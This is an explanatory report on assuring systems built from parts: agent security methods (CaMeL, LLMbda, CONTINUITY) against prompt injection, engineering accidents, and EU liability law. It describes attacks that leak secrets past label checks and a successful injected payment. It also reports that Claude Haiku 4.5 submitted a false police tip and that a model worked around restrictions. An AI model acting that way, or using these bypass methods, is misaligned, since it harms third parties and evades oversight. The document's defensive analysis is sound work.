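Metere treats the scripts and the model separately. A script is an ordinary program, so an analyser can calculate the most it could do without running it. Nobody can analyse a language model that way, so Metere assumes that the model might request anything and has the surrounding software reject any call that needs an undeclared permission. A third method searches every short sequence of calls for a violation. With 10 permissions and sequences of 8 calls, a computer can search all 11⁸ (about 214 million) possibilities.

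The argument assumes that the surrounding software intercepts every tool call. Metere demonstrates the methods on a sample skill, so their performance on a large collection of real skills is unknown. Metere also runs a consultancy that publishes an implementation.

Any such proof is also limited in what it can establish about a skill. *PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes two skills that send an email using identical code. One skill's written instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, while the other's tell it to copy a password into the message. A proof that the code uses only the permission to send email holds equally for both. *PACE* proves that if the evidence gathered before use is the same for a safe skill and a leaking one, no sound procedure can use that evidence to remove the check on outgoing messages.

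They therefore check each call immediately before it runs, when the actual message is available. Their method has a certified version with proved guarantees and a more permissive version that can restore a call after a block is proposed. All their experiments used the permissive version. It had the lowest attack rate in 62 of 79 comparisons, but those results don't measure the certified version.

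### Information flow

A gate can look up whether an agent may send money, but to decide whether a malicious email caused the payment, it has to know where the account number came from. Information-flow control attaches a label to every piece of data and keeps it attached as the data move through the system. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes the basic steps:

1. Each value receives a label that records its source and how far to trust it.
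2. When software combines two values, the result keeps both sources and takes the lower level of trust.
3. Before a tool runs, the software checks the label on each input against what that input requires.

Under these rules, a number calculated from a trusted record and an untrusted web page counts as untrusted. Checking each of a tool's inputs separately lets an agent quote a web page in the body of an email, but not take the recipient's address from that page.

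These checks can also block legitimate work. *AGATE* (2026) separates permission to act from permission to move data. In 6 of 11 legitimate file-processing scenarios, the data check refused something at least once, usually because the task involved reusing text from a file.

Labels alone do not work well with a single language model. Once the model has read an untrusted email, anything it produces might reflect that email, so the software has to treat all its later output as untrusted. CaMeL, which researchers including Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr introduced in 2025, avoids this by using two models:

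1. A planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted data. It writes a program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. A reading model sees the untrusted data and extracts values from them, such as an amount or an address. It cannot call tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, passes values between the steps and tracks their labels.
4. Before each sensitive tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

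An email that contains "send all the money to this account" cannot add a payment to the plan, because the planning model never reads the email. But if the plan already includes a payment, the email might change the amount or the recipient, so the system also needs the label checks. Labels can't prevent harm from a false value whose source the policy trusts.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found ways for secrets to leak past CaMeL's labels. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a customer is rich. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email if the balance is high, because the decision depends on a secret. But a program could start by assuming that the customer is rich and reverse the assumption if the balance is low. When the balance is high, that step never runs, so CaMeL never marks the assumption as secret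 and the email goes out.

Secrets can also leak through the software around CaMeL's interpreter. When CaMeL blocks a program, a loop outside the label tracking can try again. Whether each attempt is blocked reveals one bit about the secret, so an attacker could extract all of it with enough attempts.

To rule out such mistakes, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. A program in LLMbda can send a message to a model, receive a reply, copy a conversation temporarily, or clear it. Every value has a label, which can include U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. When values are combined, the result's label includes everything in theirs. The conversation has a label too, so if a program sends the model an untrusted email, the model's replies count as untrusted from then on.

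The programmer can avoid this by asking the model about the email in a temporary copy of the conversation, which the program then discards. Only the labelled answer enters the main conversation. This lets the programmer separate planning from reading, as CaMeL does, when it is useful.

The main result, a noninterference theorem, is that an untrusted web page cannot influence any part of an agent's result that isn't labelled untrusted, nor can a secret influence any part that isn't labelled secret. Because language models are random, the theorem is about probabilities. If two runs differ only in the untrusted page or the secret, and both always finish, every result that an observer may see has exactly the same probability in each.

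There is one exception, because hidden data may affect whether a program finishes at all. If the two runs fail to finish with probabilities *n*₁ and *n*₂, and Δ is the statistical distance between their visible results, then

Δ ≤ (*n*₁ + *n*₂) / 2

For example, if each run fails to finish 2 percent of the time, the probability of any visible result can differ by at most 2 percentage points between the two runs.

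Useful agents sometimes have to act on untrusted data, so LLMbda has an instruction called "endorse" that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. This weakens the protection against attackers who tamper with data, but a further theorem shows that it does not weaken the protection of secrets. Endorsements appear explicitly in the program, so a reviewer can find every place where it deliberately weakens the protection against tampering.

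Garby and colleagues proved all this in Lean. The theorems cover every program in the language, including agents that write and run new code. They also cover the interpreter that runs the agent. Apart from the trust in tools and hardware that every such proof needs, the guarantee relies on several things:

- The model's replies follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the conversation so far.
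- Unproved code that sends each request to the model over the network works correctly.
- The developer of the tools labels every data source correctly and puts a check in front of every sensitive action.
- All data sources are inside the program. Garby and colleagues call this a limitation, since a real agent deals with outside services.

### Results on the AgentDojo banking tests

AgentDojo is a public set of tests in which agents do routine tasks while reading data that may contain attacks. Its banking part has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill, and 9 attacks. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and ran it on all 144 combinations of task and attack, three times with each of three models. The attack succeeded in two of these 1,296 runs.

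The total overstates how hard the test was. In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack needed a tool call that the plan for the user's task would not contain, so planning before reading was usually enough to defeat it. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including both successful attacks.

The researchers also ran CaMeL on two of the models, with and without its policy checks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

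| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, label checks on | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Turning on the policy checks roughly halved CaMeL's usefulness. It improved security only slightly on these tests, because the division between planning and reading had already stopped nearly all the attacks. Without the checks, 5 attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs, and with them none succeeded in 588.

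The comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, and Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. The margins of error are also wide, about 25 percentage points either way, because there were only 16 tasks. CaMeL's own evaluation, which covers more than banking, found a much smaller drop in completed tasks. According to Yu and colleagues, the drop ranged from 3 to 32 points across its six main model configurations, and in the headline case CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent without protection.

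Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the contents and paid. When the researchers removed the "endorse" instruction, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks that required acting on a file. The completion rate with the model Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75 to 62.5 percent.

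On the banking tests, the NOMOS gate reduced successful attacks from 46.5 percent to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent. One of the gate's rules allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the gate refused the attacker's account number and also the real one, because both appeared only in the file.

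In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent an injected payment to somebody the user had paid before, which the policy permits.

### Controls that fail when joined

An integrator who wants all three promises usually has to combine several products. Combining layers can stop more attacks. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), 98.3 percent of attacks succeeded with no controls, 43.6 percent with a tool gate, and 7.7 percent in the deployed configuration, which had further layers. However, the layers' rules can conflict. In the same study, a sandbox would have refused 6 of 54 legitimate requests because its list of writable folders differed from the gate's.

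A more dangerous mismatch occurs when information changes as it passes from one control to another. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a gate that approves a payment to "merchant 9". An adapter program then looks up the merchant's bank account number and puts it into the payment order. If the adapter is faulty or compromised, it may insert an attacker's account instead. The last control confirms that the order has a valid signature and uses an approved tool, and the money goes to the attacker. Both controls have worked as designed, but neither has checked that the account in the order belongs to the merchant the gate approved.

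Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, tested combinations of controls against 2,560 simulated attacks. The attacks came from 32 kinds of fault in four settings, including payments and email.

| Controls in place | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | 100% |
| Policy gate | 96.9% |
| Policy gate that also checks data sources | 84.4% |
| Permit tied to the exact final action | 81.3% |
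| Policy gate and permit together | 65.6% |
| CONTINUITY | 0% |

CONTINUITY applies assume-guarantee contracts. It requires each program to pass on a signed record of what it received, what it changed and why the change was allowed. For example, an adapter that replaces "merchant 9" with an account number needs a separate statement from a trusted directory that the two match. The final control checks the whole chain of records before any action is taken.

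These percentages are weak evidence about real attacks. Zheng and Yang designed both the faults and the defence, the weaker combinations are simplified models, not real products, and the tests used no language model. The 65.6 percent figure depends mostly on which faults they chose to include. The payment example is more convincing because it shows exactly how two sound controls can fail together.

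Their theorem also has demanding conditions. Every route to a harmful action must pass through the final control, so an agent that can make the same payment through a web browser can bypass it. The trusted directory must also be correct. Zheng and Yang state that if a trusted source is wrong, their system can "faithfully preserve and enforce an incorrect conclusion".

### The wrong dose

The invented hospital's database is such a source. Suppose the hospital adds a sandbox and information-flow control to its tool gate, and all of them work perfectly.

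| Promise | The hospital's rule | The request for 18 units an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | The agent can reach only the patient's record, the drug database and the tool gate | The agent used nothing else |
| Authorisation | The agent may request a rate for this drug, up to 20 | 18 is below the limit |
| Information flow | Only the patient's record and the drug database may influence the rate | The rate came from the database |

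Every rule holds, but a patient whose highest safe rate is 10 receives a rate of 18. No attacker was involved, and the agent did what the hospital asked.

If the hospital labeled the database untrusted, the software would block the old rate, but it would also block every correct rate, much as the NOMOS gate blocked the genuine bill. If the hospital endorsed the database's answers so that the agent could use them, the old rate would pass again.

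More precise rules about consent don't solve the problem either. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that accepts only the user's original request as evidence of what the user wants. The user may also authorise something indirectly by giving a criterion for choosing from a list that a tool returns. A doctor who asks for the database's recommended rate has authorised whatever number the database recommends, even if it is wrong, and the monitor can confirm that the agent copied it correctly.

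Garby and colleagues suggest limiting the damage from an endorsement by accepting only a few values. If an agent has to sort an email into one of *n* categories, an attacker who controls the email can influence which category is chosen but cannot insert any other text, so the attacker's influence is at most log₂ *n* bits. This works well when every permitted value is harmless. But if the hospital accepted only the two rates that the manufacturer has recommended for patients with weak kidneys, the old 18 and the new 9, the database's influence would be limited to one bit and it could still cause the old rate to be used.

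## Accidents and outages traced to assumptions about other parts

The overdose in the invented hospital happens because the agent relies on a database that nobody has checked. Real accidents have had similar causes, and official investigators have reconstructed some of them second by second.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the guidance unit, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The failure went as follows:

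1. One part of the software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that a late hold in the countdown would not force a new alignment taking 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 did not need this, but its engineers left the software as it was.
2. The alignment software calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number grew too large.
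3. The conversion failed, and the unit shut down its processor, as its specification required after any such error.
4. The rocket carried a backup unit with identical hardware and software. It had failed for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier.
5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

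Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of the horizontal velocity figure on Ariane 4. In contract terms, the unit guaranteed correct data if the flight path kept this number below 32,767. But nobody had put that assumption where the next user would see it. The source code contained no explanation for leaving the variables unprotected, and the Board found that the volume of other documents had unintentionally hidden the decision from outside reviewers.

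The partners in the project had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the guidance unit's specification. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but never with the accelerations of an Ariane 5 launch. Simulations of the complete flight might have caught the mistake if they had included the real units, as originally planned. In 1992 the project replaced the units with software models, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified as equipment. The Board accepted the technical reasons for this, but thought it risky to treat separate tests of the unit, or its record on the older rocket, as proof that it would work in the new one.

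The Board blamed no single company. The supplier had followed its specification when it made the processor shut down, and partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which variables to protect. All the major partners had taken part in the reviews and missed the problem too. The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, state all restrictions on the use of each item, and give the documents that justify design decisions the same attention as the code. It also asked for "clear cut authority and responsibility" among the partners, which suggests that sharing the decisions so widely had contributed to the failure.

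The Board's advice about the shutdown is harder to generalise. Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the backup is probably healthy. But a design fault is present in both units, so the Board wanted sensors to keep sending their best estimates. That suits a rocket, which cannot stop in flight. In other systems, a bad estimate that looks like a good measurement can be worse than no output.

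### The Boeing 737 MAX

A bad measurement of this sort started both 737 MAX accidents. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019, killing 157. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing had assessed the relevant hazard.

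The MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail. It acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted and either of two sensors reported a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reported angle stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds.

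On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and on the Ethiopian flight the difference reached 59 degrees. MCAS responded to the false readings as its designers had specified, more than 20 times in six minutes on the Lion Air flight.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and rated this hazard "major", which is above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection the design must have. Boeing based it on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume this.

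Boeing checked the rating with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault behind it. In the real flights, the same fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the pilots' response.

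Boeing made the same error as someone who tests a checker on made-up mistakes. It measured how pilots respond when MCAS acts and everything else is normal, although it needed to know how they respond when a bad sensor triggers it. One broken sensor caused both the dangerous movement and the alarms that made it harder to diagnose.

The assumption had some basis. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew had the same fault, eventually switched off the motor and flew on with manual trim. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched off the motor too, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the motor was on again in the last half-minute, when MCAS made its final movement. After the first crash, and four months before the second, the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the effects of a faulty sensor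 and tell pilots to leave the motor off.

The NTSB did not analyse the pilots' actions in its report, leaving that to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. It made all seven of its recommendations to the FAA, whose guidance had permitted the assumptions without clearly explaining how to treat multiple alerts. Boeing used the same assumptions on all its models, and the NTSB wanted other manufacturers to re-examine theirs. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, issued by the Democratic majority in 2020, blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA.

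The FAA had certified the MAX as a complete aircraft, but the assessment still considered the hazard separately from its cause and treated the pilots as a component with a guaranteed response time. Certifying the whole system therefore does not by itself solve the problem of partial assurance. The safety case for the invented hospital would treat the nurse the same way if it assumed that a nurse will notice a dangerous rate.

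### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber also relied on a person, after it had switched off an automatic safeguard. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

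Volvo had built the car with automatic braking to help a human driver avoid collisions. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber confirmed it had disabled this function because the car was designed for a human driver and the braking was not compatible at the time with Uber's system. This was a reasonable concern, since the function relied on an assumption about its use that was false in the new vehicle, and two systems that can each apply the brakes may interfere with each other. But removing a part also removes the protection it gave, which something else must then provide.

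The new driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. A car at the road's limit of 45 miles an hour covers about 113 metres in that time. But the system never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB presentation quoted in Bus and Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, it was too late for the response its designers had specified.

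The remaining safeguard was the operator behind the wheel, who was watching a video on a phone, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The unit running the tests had no formal safety plan and no safety division of its own.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of its operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of such tests and mentioned that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk. This ranking is debatable, because an organisation that asks one person to watch a machine that usually drives itself should expect that person's attention to lapse sometimes. Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated the difficulty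 of the task.

Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. The claim is plausible, but the engineers revised the software knowing which crash it had to avoid.

### Six ways an external service can fail

Boeing, Uber and the Ariane partners could inspect the parts they relied on, but an integrator usually can't inspect an external service and has to work out from the service's answers whether something is wrong.

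| The service is | In the invented hospital | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The drug database does not answer | A time limit |
| Late | The answer arrives after the nurse has had to act | A time limit, and a time on each message |
| Stale | The answer is last month's rate | A date on the rate itself |
| Wrong | Someone at the database company typed 90 instead of 9 | A second, independent source |
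| Tampered with | An attacker has changed the rate | A digital signature by whoever set the rate |
| Silently changed | The company starts giving rates in different units | A version number, or regular questions with known answers |

The first two are the easiest to notice and the last is probably the hardest, because every answer may be correct under the new rules. An unannounced update to a language model can cause the same problem.

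A service can also fail in more than one of these ways at once, and some of the checks rely on their own assumptions. For example, a signature shows that nobody altered the rate after signing, so it doesn't help if the attacker altered the rate before then.

### Safe messages over an untrusted network

Factory engineers have a well-developed method for some of these failures. An emergency-stop button may have to reach a machine through the same cables and switches that carry ordinary production data, and certifying all that equipment would be expensive. IEC 61784-3, the international standard for safety communication on industrial networks, lets engineers treat the network as a "black channel". They assume very little about what happens inside it and put the checks at the two ends:

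1. The sender adds a running number to each message, an identifier for the connection, and a checksum, which is a short number calculated from the rest of the message.
2. The network carries all this as ordinary data.
3. The receiver recalculates the checksum and compares the running number and identifier with what it expects. A timer checks that valid messages keep arriving.
4. If a check fails, the receiver puts the machine into a safe state, usually by stopping it.

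The running number reveals missing, repeated or out-of-order messages. The identifier reveals messages from the wrong sender, the checksum reveals messages the network has altered, and the timer reveals late messages. Until someone presses the button, it keeps sending a message that it hasn't been pressed, so the machine stops if the cable is cut.

Engineers can also estimate how often an altered message will get through. A 32-bit checksum has 2³² possible values, so a randomly scrambled message has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing. If *v* is the number of messages an hour and *p* is the share that the network corrupts, the rate of undetected errors is roughly

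*v* × *p* × 2⁻³²

Suppose a device receives 100 messages a second, or 360,000 an hour, and the network corrupts one in 100,000. About 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors an hour would go undetected, or one in well over 100,000 years. The standard normally reserves 1 percent of a safety function's permitted failure rate for communication, and at SIL 3 that share is 10⁻⁹ an hour. This hypothetical device narrowly passes, but it would fail if the network became twice as noisy. Designers therefore calculate with a pessimistic noise level instead of the measured one.

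The method is a success for partial assurance. Engineers can replace a network switch with an uncertified one from another maker, and the safety argument still holds because it does not depend on the switch.

But the sender calculates the checksum after choosing the value, so the checksum cannot show whether the value is true. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor reported an angle of 74.5 degrees. A black channel would have delivered that number intact. It would also have delivered the diagnostic data that Ariane's main computer mistook for flight data, unless the message format had distinguished the two.

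The receiver needs a second source of information to detect a false value. The Ethiopian aircraft had one in its right sensor, which differed from the left by 59 degrees. The second source must be independent, because two drug databases that copy the same monthly list will match even when the list is out of date.

The checksum also gives little protection against an attacker, who can alter a message and calculate a new checksum for it. Protecting against this requires cryptography with a secret key. Step 4 works only if the machine has a safe state, which a press or conveyor belt usually has but a rocket in flight does not.

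### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Stopping is often the safest action for a driverless car that is uncertain how to proceed, but it is less safe when many cars stop at once while a city is trying to clear its streets.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* reports that the city's Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay at home, and that police and fire crews directed traffic at important junctions.

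Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also "request a confirmation check" before going ahead. A human answers the request, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. During the power cut, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

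The cars depended on remote staff as a service, and that service responded late because the requests were not independent. On an ordinary day, individual cars meet broken traffic lights at different times and places. A power cut puts out hundreds of lights together, so the cars all send requests in the same hour. Outsourcing was not the cause, since Waymo ran the service itself.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how abruptly such a service can fail. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 8 arrive, nobody waits long. If 15 arrive, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour, 150 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front, a delay that planners could not have predicted from average demand over the year.

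Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller power cuts. The assumption that someone would answer promptly was therefore reasonable at first, but it became false as the fleet grew, even though nobody changed the part that failed.

Waymo's remedy is to give its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, but it also makes the cars rely more on their own decisions and on another source of data, which could be late or wrong during an emergency. Waymo also plans to change its emergency procedures and give first responders more training.

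Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately and not as part of a larger system, and better information for each car may not solve the problem. In Spera's terms, each car was safe alone, and the trouble came from having many of them on the same street.

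Hoodline (2025) reports that city officials sharply criticised Waymo over the stalled cars. Most of the explanation for the delays comes from Waymo itself, which has not published how many cars stopped or how long they waited.

A service can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its engineering. In June 2026, Anthropic's two most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, went offline after a dispute with the US government. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary of concerns that users could bypass the models' safeguards. Officials accused Anthropic of not taking the matter seriously, while Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls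 to force the withdrawal on 12 June, and the models returned on 1 July.

No measure of a data centre's reliability would have predicted those 19 days. An integrator could have switched to another model, but the safety evidence for the first model would not have covered the second. A hospital that plans to use a backup model has to assess it while the first one is still available.

### A false tip to the police

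In the cases so far, a system was harmed by something it relied on. An AI agent can also harm a service whose operators never agreed to be part of the system.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described several such incidents, some on websites run by US government agencies. In one, the company had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip through the site's form.

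The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of forbidden actions works only if it includes every harmful one. Allowing the model only to read pages would have blocked the tip without anyone having to foresee it, but would also have made the test, which was about performing tasks, much less useful.

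The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted it on 7 October, 81 days later. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable, and said technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

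Anthropic judged that the incidents had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for this tip, but the safeguard that worked was the police site's spam filter. Anthropic had no agreement with the police about that filter and could not have relied on it in a safety argument. A more convincing tip might have got through and wasted investigators' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

Anthropic attributes most of the reported behaviour to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. The police tip looks like a different problem, because none of the listed restrictions blocked the model, so more training against workarounds might not solve it. Anthropic's other response deals with both problems by turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

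The police department received a tip that was delivered correctly but was false. Any organisation with a public web form now has to expect more false messages, whether or not it uses AI.

### Estimating the frequency of such failures

Accidents are good evidence of how systems fail. The Ariane investigators recovered both guidance units, read their memories and reproduced the failure in simulations using the actual flight path, so there is little doubt about what happened. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from accidents alone, because they leave out the cases where nothing went wrong.

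The 737 MAX figures don't show how often crews fail to cope when a faulty sensor triggers MCAS. The NTSB's report describes three such flights, two of which crashed, but if another crew had dealt with the same fault quickly and landed safely, their flight might never have become part of an accident investigation. Waymo's figure leaves out the failures instead. It counts more than 7,000 dark signals that the cars passed, but without the number of cars that got stuck, we can't tell whether the problem was rare or common.

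False assumptions can also go unnoticed for years if they do no harm. Every Ariane 4 with this guidance unit flew with the same unprotected conversion, and investigators had no reason to look at it until it caused harm on a different rocket.

A study that examines every use of a system avoids much of this difficulty. Hsu and colleagues analysed logs that included infusions that went well, so they could show that the assumption that the drug library was up to date was often false, but that this rarely made a detectable difference. Their findings cover one assumption in one health system, so they can't be used to estimate how often the assumptions behind an AI agent fail.

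The hypothetical hospital could collect the same kind of evidence before anyone is hurt. Each week, a pharmacist could check a sample of the database's rates and record every error, including harmless ones. The sample would have to cover different drugs and updates, because a single missed update can make the same rate wrong for hundreds of patients.

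## Who is legally responsible when an assembled system causes harm

Accident investigators explain what went wrong but usually leave others to decide who must pay. Safety law sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt, such as assessing a system and keeping records about it, and regulators can penalise a company that neglects them. Liability law determines who owes compensation after harm occurs. A company can have obligations under one and not the other.

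### The provider under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most of the duties for a "high-risk" AI system on its provider, roughly the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. When several companies contribute to a system, Article 25 determines which of them is the provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026.

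For many regulated products, the provider is the manufacturer of the finished product. If a high-risk AI system is a safety component of a medical device, and the device's manufacturer sells the two together under its own name, the manufacturer is the provider even if another company trained the AI. The same applies if the manufacturer adds the AI under its own name after the device is on sale.

Other organisations become providers if they put their name on somebody else's high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital might buy a general-purpose agent to summarise letters and later have it draft infusion rates. If the new use is high-risk, the hospital becomes the provider.

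Whether the new use is high-risk may be unclear. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment, and European law lets hospitals make some devices for their own patients without one. Calling the agent a drafting aid would not settle the question. The law firm Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises that the ways an AI system in a regulated product could realistically fail can also make it high-risk, whatever its stated purpose.

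When a new provider takes over, the original one loses that role but has to help. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. This resembles the safety manual that comes with a car part. However, the original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the hospital with all of a provider's duties but no right under this rule to the information it needs.

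### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25 also covers companies that never become providers. Anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the provider. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. In the invented hospital, it might specify how often the database company updates its rates and how it announces changes.

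The Act's introductory paragraphs mention suppliers involved in training, retraining, testing and integrating AI (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 88*). Real companies may still be difficult to fit into these roles. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, says that the chains of companies behind AI systems are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles.

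The agreement also doesn't guarantee that the service is right. A database company could truthfully write that it updates its rates monthly, and an old rate would still stay in the database for weeks. Article 25 doesn't specify what a hospital should do if a large supplier offers only its standard terms. The EU's AI Office may publish model terms, but nobody has to use them.

People who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the agreement, unless what they offer is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption makes sense because a volunteer cannot negotiate with every company that downloads a program. An integrator that uses an exempt tool has to find out for itself what it needs to know, although it can at least read the code.

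These duties are not yet in force. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Paul, Weiss, the high-risk duties now apply from these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
- **2 August 2028** for AI that is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product such as a medical device.

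### The EU Product Liability Directive

Compensation comes under a different law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

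The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to write it into national law. Until a correction in May 2026, the text said "after 9 December". The previous directive continues to apply only to products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day.

Under the directive, software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but information, such as the contents of an e-book, does not. A "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, counts as a component. One example in the recitals, the directive's introductory explanations, is traffic data supplied continuously to a navigation system.

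The manufacturer of the whole product is liable for a defective component if the component was within its control. A component is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer connected it, or authorised or consented to someone else doing so. Making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand does not count as consent. Internet access is not a related service, but a product that becomes dangerous when it loses internet access may be defective.

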